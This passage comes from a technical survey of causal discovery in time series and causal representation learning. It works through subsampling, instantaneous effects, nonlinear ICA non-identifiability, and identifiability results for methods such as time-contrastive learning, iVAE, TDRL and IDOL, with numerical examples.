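If we read this causally, it contains two errors. It puts the effect of X₂ on X₁ at 1.0 instead of 0.5, because Z drives both, and it gives X₃ a direct effect on X₁ when there is none. But the predictions still give the correct effect of setting X₃ to 1 on X₁ two steps later. They imply 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the true effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two errors cancel for any values of the coefficients. Z can influence X₃ only through earlier values of X₂, which are recorded, so an analyst who accounts for the full recorded history gets the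 effect of X₃ right without observing Z.

They also give a front-door criterion for cases where X₃ shares a hidden cause with X₁. If X₃ affects X₁ only through X₂, and the hidden cause does not directly affect X₂, the analyst can estimate the effect of X₃ on X₂ and that of X₂ on X₁ separately, then multiply them to get the effect of X₃ on X₁.

Using such criteria requires a graph that shows where the hidden causes enter, and the recording alone does not supply one. The graph also extends back in time without a beginning, but *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) shows that a bounded segment is enough to determine whether a given effect is identifiable, so the algorithm does not have to process the entire past.

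### Sampling slower than the process

When a process is recorded too slowly, the values that each variable takes between samples are lost. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) describes a process in which V₃ influences V₁, and V₁ influences V₂. If only every second step is recorded, V₃ seems to influence V₂ directly. Someone who wanted to control V₂ might then think they had to intervene on both V₁ and V₃, when intervening on V₁ alone would be enough.

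Slow sampling can also make arrows disappear. Let

X(t) = 0.8 Y(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + noise,

with independent noises of variance 1. X and Y drive each other strongly. Substituting one equation into the other gives X(t) = 0.64 X(t−2) + noise, and likewise for Y, and the combined noises at every second step turn out to be independent. A recording of every second step therefore shows two unrelated series. It has exactly the same distribution as a recording of

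X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = 0.8 Y(t−1) + noise,

where X and Y have no contact with each other. Unlimited data would not help, and neither would knowing the sampling rate. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Danks and Plis (2013): the graph at the true timescale is usually underdetermined even when the sampling rate is known and small.

How much this matters depends on the intervention. *Time Series* notes that a model of the slow recording can be correct for interventions at the recorded moments. In the example, nudging X at one recorded step leaves Y unchanged at the next, because the effect reaches Y between the two recordings and has returned to X by the second. But if someone holds X at 1 throughout, the average of Y rises to 0.8 in the system with mutual influence and stays at zero in the other.

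Hyttinen and colleagues address the ambiguity by listing every fast graph compatible with the slow one. They prove that deciding whether any such graph exists is NP-complete when only the directed edges of the slow graph are given, so no known method solves every case quickly. A general-purpose constraint solver still handled sparse graphs of up to 65 variables within an hour, compared with 35 variables for the best earlier method.

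Liu, Sun and colleagues (*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, 2023) recover the whole graph without assuming any particular form for the equations. Their method uses a later recorded value of each variable as a stand-in for its unrecorded value. The stand-in must carry information about the value it replaces, but in the example of mutual influence it carries none, because an unrecorded value of X never affects a recorded value of X.

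Related problems arise when an instrument averages over an interval instead of sampling single moments, or when it adds noise. Suppose that X causes Y with a delay and the readings of X are noisy. Y's past then contains information about the true past of X that the readings of X lack, so it can improve the prediction of X, and a false arrow appears from Y to X.

### Effects within a single step

If X affects Y within one recorded step, time stamps don't show which came first. Adding the present value of X to the prediction of Y doesn't solve the problem, because each series then helps to predict the other and the analysis finds arrows in both directions (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2012, *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*).

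The past can still give the direction away. Let

X(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.5 X(t) + noise,

with Gaussian noises of variance 1. The past of X helps to predict Y, with a weight of 0.25, because it contains information about the present of X. The past of Y does not help to predict X. An ordinary Granger test therefore finds the right arrow, although the weight understates the effect. If X had no memory, its past would contain no information about its present, and the test would miss the arrow altogether.

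There is a rival model in which the within-step arrow points the other way:

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.25 X(t−1) + noise
X(t) = 0.4 Y(t) + 0.4 X(t−1) − 0.2 Y(t−1) + noise

With suitable noise variances, the rival model gives the same distribution as the original. Setting X(t) to 1 raises the average of Y(t) by 0.5 in the original model but leaves it unchanged in the rival. In the rival, Y(t−1) affects X(t) directly with weight −0.2 and through Y(t) with weight 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Faithfulness excludes the rival because these two effects cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence.

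*Time Series* gives the general result that if every series depends on its own past and the summary graph has no loops, the conditional independences determine the full graph, including the direction of within-step arrows. The no-loop condition excludes systems with feedback between series, such as a paddle that follows a ball and also deflects it. When lagged arrows run both ways between X and Y, the direction of a within-step arrow between them can remain undetermined.

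### Cancellation and determinism

In linear models, faithfulness fails when the effects along different paths cancel. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) makes the standard point that this has probability zero if the coefficients come from a smooth distribution. This argument has the same weakness as the measure-zero argument in the previous section. Engineers design some controllers to cancel disturbances, and a perfectly cancelled disturbance would seem to have no effect.

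Determinism can also make tests based on prediction miss a causal effect. Suppose that X copies the previous value of Y, and Y copies the previous value of X. Each fully determines the other's next value, but X's past adds nothing to the prediction of Y, because Y always equals its own value two steps earlier.

Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give a chaotic example:

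X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) (1 − X(t−1))
Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) (1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1))

X causes Y and not the reverse, but two successive values of Y are enough to calculate X exactly. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger analysis would produce a false arrow from Y to X. Under the definition given above, the analysis would instead miss the true arrow, because each series can be predicted perfectly from its own past and so neither improves the prediction of the other. Convergent cross mapping is a method that treats the ability to reconstruct X from the history of Y as evidence that X has influenced Y.

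### Methods that relax a premise

A vector autoregression of 100 series with five lags has 50,000 weights, so a full Granger analysis needs a lot of data. PCMCI, a widely used alternative, first uses conditional independence tests to narrow the list of possible causes of each variable. It then tests each remaining arrow while holding fixed the likely causes of both the effect and the supposed cause. Controlling for the causes of the supposed cause prevents exaggerated test results when series depend strongly on their own past. PCMCI can detect nonlinear effects, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and considers only lagged arrows. According to Elvira, its successor PCMCI+ adds within-step arrows. Butler and colleagues list LPCMCI as a variant that relaxes the assumption about hidden causes.

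Other methods restrict the form of the equations. If Y = aX + noise, with noise independent of X, then fitting X as a linear function of Y leaves a remainder that depends on Y, unless all the variables are Gaussian. VARLINGAM, also called TS-LiNGAM, uses this difference between the two directions to orient within-step arrows in time series with linear equations.

TiMINo, a method by Peters and colleagues, extends the idea to nonlinear equations with additive noise. For each series, the algorithm fits an equation that uses the past of all series and the present of the others, then checks whether the residuals are independent of the other series. It places the series that passes most clearly last in the causal order and repeats the procedure with the rest. If no series passes, it outputs "I do not know".

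They tried this on simulated data in which a hidden series affected X after one step and Y after two, as milk affects butter and cheese. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 steps each, with strongly non-Gaussian noise. Granger analysis and TS-LiNGAM wrongly inferred that X causes Y, however long the memory of the hidden series was. TiMINo gave no answer, which was correct given its assumptions. All the methods failed when the noise was Gaussian and the hidden series had no memory. This is the same case as the worked example with U above, where the two explanations have identical distributions.

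Abstaining is not always this reliable. Peters and colleagues warn that the independence test may fail to reject a wrong model when there is little data, and may reject a good model over a trivial misfit when there is a lot.

### Performance on real series

The accuracy of these methods outside simulations is hard to measure because the true graph behind a real recording is seldom known. *TimeGraph* (2025) gives this as a reason for building a benchmark from artificial series, with trends, seasons and, in some versions, hidden common causes. *Composable Causality* (2026) tests eight discovery methods on simulated series from nine graphs of four to eight variables, under conditions that include drift and missing values. Such tests can show which violations of its assumptions damage a method, but not which violations are present in a hospital's or a central bank's data. Elvira judges that real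 data often violate the assumptions of Granger analysis.

Rivers are a partial exception, and *CausalRivers* (2025) uses them for a benchmark on real series. Water flows downhill, so a map shows which measuring station can influence which. River data also have two of the difficulties described above. Rain over neighbouring valleys raises several rivers at once, and a flood may pass two nearby stations between readings.

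## Why watching alone leaves the hidden variables undetermined

The methods of the previous section start from a list of measured series. Time stamps help direct the arrows between them, because no effect comes before its cause. A learner watching a video has no such list. Everything in one frame comes before everything in the next, whichever variables we use to describe the frames, so we cannot use the order of the frames to choose the variables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, note that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given, and they call finding them a central problem.

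### Independent component analysis

The classical form of the problem, independent component analysis (ICA), ignores time. A learner observes mixtures of independent hidden variables, called sources, and tries to recover them. For example, it might try to recover individual voices from the recordings of microphones that each pick up several speakers.

If the mixing is linear, whether a learner can recover the sources depends on their distribution. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian sources depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them gives another pair of independent standard Gaussians, and a learner cannot tell from the recordings which pair produced them. Rotating non-Gaussian sources generally changes their joint density. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* explains that a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking,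 more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings.

This no longer works if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that such a problem has infinitely many solutions with independent components, by generalising a construction that Georges Darmois had published in 1952. Take two recorded variables, X₁ and X₂, and keep X₁ as the first component. For the second, use the rank of X₂ among all cases with the same X₁:

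g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Whatever the value of X₁, this rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of X₁.

Suppose that the true sources s₁ and s₂ are independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and that the recordings are their sum and their difference. The construction keeps the sum. For a given sum, s₁ is equally likely to be any part of it, so the rank of the difference is s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The sum and this share are therefore independent. If we now stretch each of them so that it is again exponential with mean 1, we get

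t₁ = s₁ + s₂ − ln(1 + s₁ + s₂)
t₂ = ln(1 + s₁/s₂).

The pair (t₁, t₂) has the same joint distribution as (s₁, s₂), but t₁ and t₂ each depend on both waiting times. If s₁ rises from 1 to 2 while s₂ stays at 1, t₁ rises from 0.90 to 1.61 and t₂ from 0.69 to 1.10. Assuming that the mixing is linear would rule out this pair, but assuming only that it is smooth would not.

With more variables, the learner repeats the ranking step for each new variable, comparing its values only among cases that match on all the components already built. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes this as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard way of making a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time.

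Any recorded variable, or any smooth function of the recordings that can form part of an invertible change of coordinates, could have replaced X₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it an "absurd case" that any observed variable could count as a source if independence were the only criterion. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction also produces independent components when the true sources are dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that the system contains independent variables. The result still holds, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from it.

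### Disentanglement

Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one true variable changes only one of the learned numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled observations alone. For two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, it shows that infinitely many invertible re-codings preserve the variables' joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one.

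The proof builds a re-coding in four steps:

1. Replace each hidden variable by its rank, the probability that the variable takes a value no larger than the current one. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the standard Gaussian value with that rank.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values so that each new value combines all the old ones. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
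4. Convert them back to ranks, and the ranks back to the original scales.

For two variables that are already uniform between 0 and 1, the values (0.5, 0.9) become the Gaussian values (0, 1.28). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to uniform values gives (0.82, 0.82). If only the first true variable changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, the re-coded pair moves to (0.97, 0.50).

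A second image generator can undo the re-coding before it draws the picture, and so produce the same images with the same frequencies as the first. A representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other. The learner sees only the images, so it cannot determine which generator produced them, even with unlimited data.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images with known hidden variables. The models were variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Each method pushed these numbers to be independent. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of that push together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

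Choosing a good model was also difficult without labels. With the same score used on both data sets, the settings that scored best on one did at least as well as random settings on the other in only 59% of trials. One reason to expect trouble is that these networks usually assume standard Gaussian hidden variables, which brings back the rotation problem of linear ICA.

The theorem is about arbitrary generators. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it does not account for the structure of real generators, and that a method may happen to favour the right solution on a particular data set. That success depends on whether the method's inductive biases match the data, which we cannot confirm from the images alone.

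### A rotation that survives the addition of time

Both results assume that observations are independent of one another. A video contains more information because it shows how each state leads to the next. In some systems, but not all, this information determines the hidden variables, under assumptions that the next section covers.

Consider a ball in a shallow oval dish, filmed from above while someone shakes the dish at random. Let z₁ be its position along the long axis and z₂ its position along the short axis, both measured from the centre. The ball returns slowly along the long axis and quickly along the short one:

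z₁(t) = 0.9 z₁(t−1) + e₁(t)
z₂(t) = 0.1 z₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

The noises e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Neither variable affects the other. In matrix form this is z(t) = A z(t−1) + e(t), where A has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Now describe the same ball by its position along the two diagonals:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new noises are (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so the noise has the same form as before. To get the new equations, substitute z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2 into the old ones:

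w₁(t) = 0.5 w₁(t−1) + 0.4 w₂(t−1) + noise
w₂(t) = 0.4 w₁(t−1) + 0.5 w₂(t−1) + noise

This is a valid structural causal model with only lagged effects, independent noises and no hidden common cause. Its mixing function turns w back into z and then draws the frame, so it is as smooth and invertible as the original. The two models give every video the same probability, but the first has no arrows between its variables and the second has arrows in both directions.

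Other angles give other models:

| Rotation | Weights on each variable's own past | Weight on the other variable's past |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 45° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90° | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 |

A rotation by 90 degrees only swaps the variables and reverses the sign of one, which is harmless. Every angle in between mixes them.

Granger analysis gives no arrows between z₁ and z₂ but two between w₁ and w₂. Both results are correct for the variables supplied, so the analysis would not reveal a problem.

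Lippe and colleagues prove a more general version, in which two hidden variables may depend on the previous step in any way, including nonlinearly. If their noises are independent Gaussians with equal and constant variance, rotating the variables leaves the probability density unchanged. Recording interventions does not help if they always target both variables together. Interventions on one variable at a time can determine the axes if the learner knows which variable was targeted, as a later section explains.

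### What the two descriptions disagree about

The two models give the same forecast for a ball at any given point, so a learner that only needs to predict the next frame can use either. They differ in the effect of changing one variable while leaving the mechanism of the other alone. Suppose the ball is at the centre and an experimenter sets one variable to 1. In the first model, the average of the other variable stays at zero. In the second, that average rises to 0.4 one step later, and it settles at 0.8 if the experimenter holds the changed variable at 1 permanently.

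In the dish, changing one z and changing one w are different physical actions. Pushing the ball along the long axis changes only one of the z's, z₁, but both w's. Pushing it along a diagonal changes one w and both z's. Wang makes the same point in *Harnessing Geometric Signatures in Causal Representation Learning* with images of cars, where a model might learn make and colour, or the sum and difference of the numbers that encode them. Wang argues that as long as both choices fit, learning a causal graph among the factors makes no sense, and nobody can design an intervention that targets one of them.

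The ambiguity affects even level 1 questions about the hidden variables. Within a frame, the correlation between the two variables is zero in the first model and 0.68 in the second. The learner does not know which quantities to correlate. When the variables are measured, as in the treatment example, the data determine every correlation and leave only the effects of interventions open.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem does not address this problem because it takes the variables as given, whereas the rotation leaves them undetermined. The two models share the pixels but not the hidden variables, so "setting w₁ affects w₂" is not a statement about any single variable of the first model. A learner has to identify the hidden variables before asking which level 2 statements about them are true.

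### Preferring the simpler graph

We could choose the description with the fewest arrows. This works for the ball in the oval dish, because only rotations that line up with the axes of the dish remove the arrows between the variables. We therefore recover z₁ and z₂ up to order and sign.

It fails for a round dish, where the ball returns equally fast in every direction. If both coefficients are 0.5, A is 0.5 times the identity matrix, and rotating it changes nothing. Every pair of perpendicular axes gives the model

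w₁(t) = 0.5 w₁(t−1) + noise
w₂(t) = 0.5 w₂(t−1) + noise,

with no arrows between the variables. All the graphs are equally simple, yet the models still differ over which pushes affect one variable alone. If a motor could tilt the dish along only one line, that line would be the natural axis for describing its effect, but a video recorded with the motor off would not reveal it.

Even when the preference gives a unique answer, it can also select the wrong description. Let w₁ and w₂ be the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, measured as deviations from normal. Heat leaks between the rooms as in the second model above, so each room keeps half of its deviation and gains 0.4 of its neighbour's. The simpler graph replaces the rooms with z₁, which is proportional to the sum of the two temperatures, and z₂, which is proportional to their difference. These evolve separately, but a heater in one room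 changes both, so someone deciding where to put a heater needs the graph with more arrows.

Another version of the reply is to choose hidden variables that keep the mixing function simple, with each one influencing few of the recorded variables. Kun Zhang notes in a lecture that this approach fails when two sources influence the same set of recorded variables. The two coordinates of a ball are an example, since moving the ball in either direction changes the pixels around it. Simplicity can still be a useful assumption about how the system is built, but the recordings do not test it.

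### Finite factored sets

Some researchers have tried to build the choice of variables into the theory of causal inference. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, observes that Pearl's method does not infer causal order from statistics alone, because someone must first supply "a collection of variables". Garrabrant starts instead from a finite set of possible outcomes. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups. A factorization is a collection of variables, each with at least two groups, where every choice of one group per variable picks out exactly one outcome.

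For the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, X is the first digit, Y is the second digit, and Z is whether the digits differ. Any two of these variables determine the outcome, so there are three factorizations into two variables, plus a fourth with a single four-valued variable. Four black-or-white pixels have 16 possible states, which allow 181,880,899,201 factorizations.

Probabilities can narrow the choice. Suppose that the outcomes have the following probabilities:

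| Outcome | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

X and Z are then independent, but X and Y are dependent, as are Y and Z. The factors of a factored set must be independent, so X and Z are the only suitable pair. In this framework, one variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that determine the other. X depends on one factor and Y on both, so X comes before Y, provided that the independence of X and Z is not a coincidence. A standard analysis of X and Y alone would find only that they are dependent. But if all four outcomes are equally likely, all three pairs are independent, and the probabilities give no reason to choose one pair over another, much as in the round dish.

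*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) reformulates the theory and names causal representation learning as one motivation. An object's position is a deterministic function of the pixels, and causal graphs handle such functions badly. For example, the average of several numbers may influence a later variable, but it adds no information once the numbers are known. In general, no graph over all these variables satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. Factored space models treat functions of variables the same way as the variables themselves, and their criterion for independence applies to both.

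So far this is mainly a theory of what independence implies, not a practical way to learn from video. In *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, David Reber asked whether anyone was developing an efficient algorithm that could find objects in a video or concepts in a language model. Matthias Mayer, later one of Garrabrant's co-authors, replied that efficient inference was probably the next project, after a proof that inference in the finite case is decidable. Mayer had also nearly finished extending the framework to infinite sets. Part of the theory was still missing for uncountable sets, which are needed for continuous quantities such as a ball's position. The 2024 paper covers only discrete variables.

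## Assumptions that let passive recordings determine the hidden variables

We could describe the ball in the oval dish equally well along the dish's axes or its diagonals because its two noises were Gaussian, independent and always equally strong. Suppose someone starts shaking the dish harder along its long axis halfway through the recording, which raises the variance of e₁ from 1 to 4 while that of e₂ stays at 1. The covariance of the noises along the diagonals then rises from zero to (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so these noises are independent in the first half and dependent in the second. If we assume that the true variables have independent noises throughout, this rules out the diagonals and every other rotation that mixes the axes. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and we still couldn't tell the axes from the diagonals.

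Researchers have found several such assumptions. Each restricts how the hidden variables behave over time, so a description that mixes them violates the restriction somewhere in the recording.

### Statistics that change over time

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments, for example of equal length. They assume that the hidden variables are independent sources whose distributions differ between segments. In the simplest version, the log density of source i in segment τ is

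log p_τ(s_i) = λ_i(τ) q(s_i) + constant,

where the constant may depend on the segment. If q(s) = −s²/2, the source is Gaussian and λ_i(τ) is its inverse variance, one divided by the variance.

Their method, time-contrastive learning, trains a neural network to guess which segment a single data point came from. The best possible guesser has to compute how much more probable the point is in one segment than in another. For a recorded point x, the log density is

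log p_τ(x) = Σ_i λ_i(τ) q(s_i) + log |det J(x)| + constant,

where J contains the derivatives of the inverse of the mixing function. The J term is unknown and may be very complicated, but it is the same in every segment, so it disappears when we subtract the log density in segment 1:

log p_τ(x) − log p_1(x) = Σ_i [λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)] q(s_i) + constant.

Each segment after the first therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns q(s_1), …, q(s_n). The equations have a single solution if the matrix of differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1) has rank n. Rank n requires at least n + 1 segments, and the sources must not all change in step.

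For example, let two Gaussian sources have inverse variances (1, 1) in the first segment, (2, 1) in the second and (1, 3) in the third. Apart from constants, the differences in log-density from the first segment are −s₁²/2 and −s₂², which give the absolute value of each source. If the inverse variances are instead (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both differences are multiples of s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which stays the same under any rotation of the sources.

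The network learns its features and the weights on them together, so the features are linear mixtures of the q(s_i). Linear ICA can undo this mixing because the q(s_i) are independent and non-Gaussian. When q depends only on the size of the source, as squaring does, the sign can still be recovered, because the points where s_i = 0 divide the space of recordings into two halves and the sign is constant on each. The learner therefore recovers every source, but in unknown order and on an unknown monotonic scale.

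Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. They then used the learned features to classify what the volunteers were exposed to in other sessions: sounds, images, touch or nothing. The features worked better than those of the other methods they tried. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it can't show that the method found the true sources in the brain, because nobody knows what those are.

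Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replace the segment number with any recorded side variable u, such as a class label, the time or the previous data points. Their method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder whose hidden variables are independent given u, with densities

p(z_i | u) ∝ Q_i(z_i) exp[λ_i1(u) T_i1(z_i) + … + λ_ik(u) T_ik(z_i)].

The T's are fixed functions, such as z_i and z_i² for a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on u. The λ's must differ in linearly independent ways across nk + 1 values of u, which is 13 values for the six variables of Pong with k = 2. The theorem allows noisy recordings and more recorded variables than hidden ones. The published version also covered discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof.

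In most cases, each variable can again be recovered up to order and scale. This fails for Gaussian variables if only their means depend on u. For example, if tilting a dish by different amounts moves a ball's resting point but leaves its jitter the same in all directions, then rotating the variables and the resting points together gives an equally good description.

The usual test score is the mean correlation coefficient. Researchers pair each learned variable with a true one to make the correlations as high as possible, then average them. On simulated data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points, iVAE scored above 0.95, while three autoencoders that did not use the segment labels failed to recover the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues also built data in which one recorded channel was enough to reveal the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified these segments well without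 unmixing the sources, but iVAE still recovered them because it has to model the whole distribution.

### Temporal dependence within independent sources

Even if the statistics never change, a source that carries some memory of its past can give itself away. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, introduced permutation-contrastive learning for this case. The network learns to distinguish real pairs of consecutive frames from pairs in which a frame from a random time replaces the earlier one. The best classifier computes

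log p(x(t), x(t−1)) − log p(x(t)) − log p(x(t−1)).

The J terms cancel here too, leaving a sum with one term per source.

The theorem requires every source to be uniformly dependent. As Moniri explains in slides on the paper, this means that

∂² log p(s(t), s(t−1)) / ∂s(t) ∂s(t−1)

exists, is continuous and is never zero. The dependence must also differ from that of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian source with variance 1 and correlation ρ between steps has a mixed derivative of ρ/(1 − ρ²) everywhere, so it is uniformly dependent. But with such sources the method removes only the curved part of the mixing and leaves a linear mixture.

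Uniform dependence is a stronger condition than dependence. For example, if a source keeps 90% of its value at each step and then receives noise e with a Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|e|), its consecutive values are strongly dependent. But the log-density of the noise consists of two straight lines, so the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists.

SlowVAE handles such noise by assuming its form. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, found that the properties of objects in natural scenes mostly change very little from frame to frame and occasionally change a lot. They model each hidden variable by

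p(z_i(t) | z_i(t−1)) ∝ exp(−λ |z_i(t) − z_i(t−1)|^α), with α < 2.

When α = 1 and λ = 1, a step that moves two variables by 1 each has a log density of −2, plus a constant. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same step moves one variable by 1.41 and the other by 0, which would give −1.41 plus the same constant. The rotated variables therefore cannot follow the assumed density. The density also fixes the variables' scale, so only their order and signs remain unknown. At α = 2 the noise is Gaussian, so rotated variables also follow the assumed density and the recordings cannot rule them out.

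Both methods assume that no source influences another. In the oval dish, that assumption alone would rule out the diagonals, which need arrows in both directions. But it would also rule out the correct description of the two rooms that exchange heat, and of a paddle that follows a ball.

### Hidden variables that influence one another

Two related methods allow lagged arrows between the hidden variables. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, introduced LEAP, and Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, introduced TDRL. With effects that last one step, the model is

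z_k(t) = f_k(parents of z_k at t−1, ε_k(t)), x(t) = g(z(t)),

where g is invertible and the noises ε are independent of one another. There are no within-step effects. Given the previous state, the hidden variables at one step are therefore independent, and the log density of a transition is a sum:

log p(z(t) | z(t−1)) = η_1 + … + η_n, where η_k = log p(z_k(t) | z(t−1)).

Suppose that a learner finds another description ẑ that fits the recording and whose variables are also independent given their past. Each frame determines both descriptions, so z(t) is an invertible function of ẑ(t). Write H_ki for ∂z_k/∂ẑ_i, the rate at which true variable k changes with learned variable i. If H_ki and H_kj are both nonzero, then true variable k is spread over learned variables i and j. Yao, Chen and Zhang show in three steps that this cannot happen:

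1. Changing variables gives log p(ẑ(t) | ẑ(t−1)) = Σ_k η_k + log |det H|. Here H depends only on the current frame, so the past enters only through the η's.

2. Because the learned variables are independent given the past, the left side is a sum of terms that each contain one ẑ_i(t). Its mixed second derivative with respect to two of them, ẑ_i and ẑ_j, must vanish. Writing ′ for a derivative with respect to z_k(t), this gives

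   Σ_k [η_k″ H_ki H_kj + η_k′ ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_j] + ∂² log |det H| / ∂ẑ_i ∂ẑ_j = 0.

3. This holds for every past that could have preceded the current frame. Differentiating with respect to a past variable z_l(t−1) removes the last term:

   Σ_k [(∂η_k″/∂z_l(t−1)) H_ki H_kj + (∂η_k′/∂z_l(t−1)) ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_j] = 0.

For a fixed frame and a fixed pair i, j, the products H_ki H_kj and the derivatives ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_j are 2n unknown numbers. Their coefficients vary with the past, so each possible past adds more equations. The transitions are sufficiently varied if the 2n lists of coefficients are linearly independent as functions of the past. All the unknowns must then be zero. In particular, H_ki H_kj = 0 for every k and every pair i ≠ j, so each true variable depends on a single learned one. Only the order of the variables and a possibly curved scale for each remain undetermined, which is the element-wise grade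 of the first section. Yao, Chen and Zhang trace this kind of condition, known as sufficient variability, to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*.

Recovery fails when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. If z_k(t) = q_k(z(t−1)) + noise of variance σ_k², then η_k″ = −1/σ_k² whatever the past was, so the coefficients of the products H_ki H_kj are all zero and the equations do not restrict the products. This leaves the rotation ambiguity of the previous section. Yao, Chen and Zhang show that the ambiguity remains when the noises have different variances, because dividing each variable by the standard deviation of its noise makes the variances equal. Recovery also fails if the past has no influence, in which case the problem is ordinary nonlinear ICA.

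Gaussian noise doesn't prevent recovery of the hidden variables if its size depends on the past differently for different variables. For instance, the ball might jitter more where the dish is rough. With linear transitions, recovery depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Yao, Chen and Zhang prove recovery for noise with density proportional to exp(−λ|e|^β), where β is above 2 but not equal to 3, if every variable has at least one cause at the previous step. Yao, Sun and colleagues prove it for exponents below 2, if the matrix of influences has full rank for at least one lag. Neither result covers Gaussian noise, which has exponent 2.

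LEAP can also use labelled regimes, which are stretches of the recording with different noise distributions. In step 3, the learner then subtracts one regime's step 2 equation from another's instead of comparing pasts. This requires 2n + 1 suitable regimes. One version of TDRL uses variation across both pasts and regimes, so its condition is weaker than LEAP's.

In simulations with a fixed causal process and noise whose size depended on the past, TDRL's mean correlation coefficient was 0.95. Permutation-contrastive learning, whose assumption of independent sources was false here, scored 0.52.

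### From the variables to the lagged arrows

Once the learner knows the variables up to order and scale, it can also determine the lagged arrows between them. Rescaling each variable separately changes none of their conditional independences, so the learner can apply the strict form of Granger's criterion to the learned variables as it would to measured ones. The assumptions given earlier for measured series, including those about time order and hidden common causes, must hold here too.

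The assumption of independent noises selects the variables and excludes hidden common causes among them. If it is false, both the variables and the arrows between them may be wrong.

With the graph, the learner can adjust for the past as before to predict the effect of moving a hidden variable. The prediction is on an unknown scale. Raising the second learned variable from 0.3 to 0.5 may mean lifting the ball by ten pixels, but confirming this requires comparing the learned variable with the real ball.

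### Sparse influences and within-step effects

If variables affect one another within a time step, they are no longer independent given the past, and step 2 of the proof fails. In *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) repair the proof for systems in which each variable has few direct relations with others. They call their method IDOL.

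They use a Markov network, an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. If two variables have no link, the mixed second derivative of the log density is zero, so the argument above still applies to that pair. If the transitions are varied enough, which now requires an extra condition for every link, no true variable can depend on two learned variables that are unlinked. The learner then chooses, among the descriptions that fit, one whose network has the fewest links.

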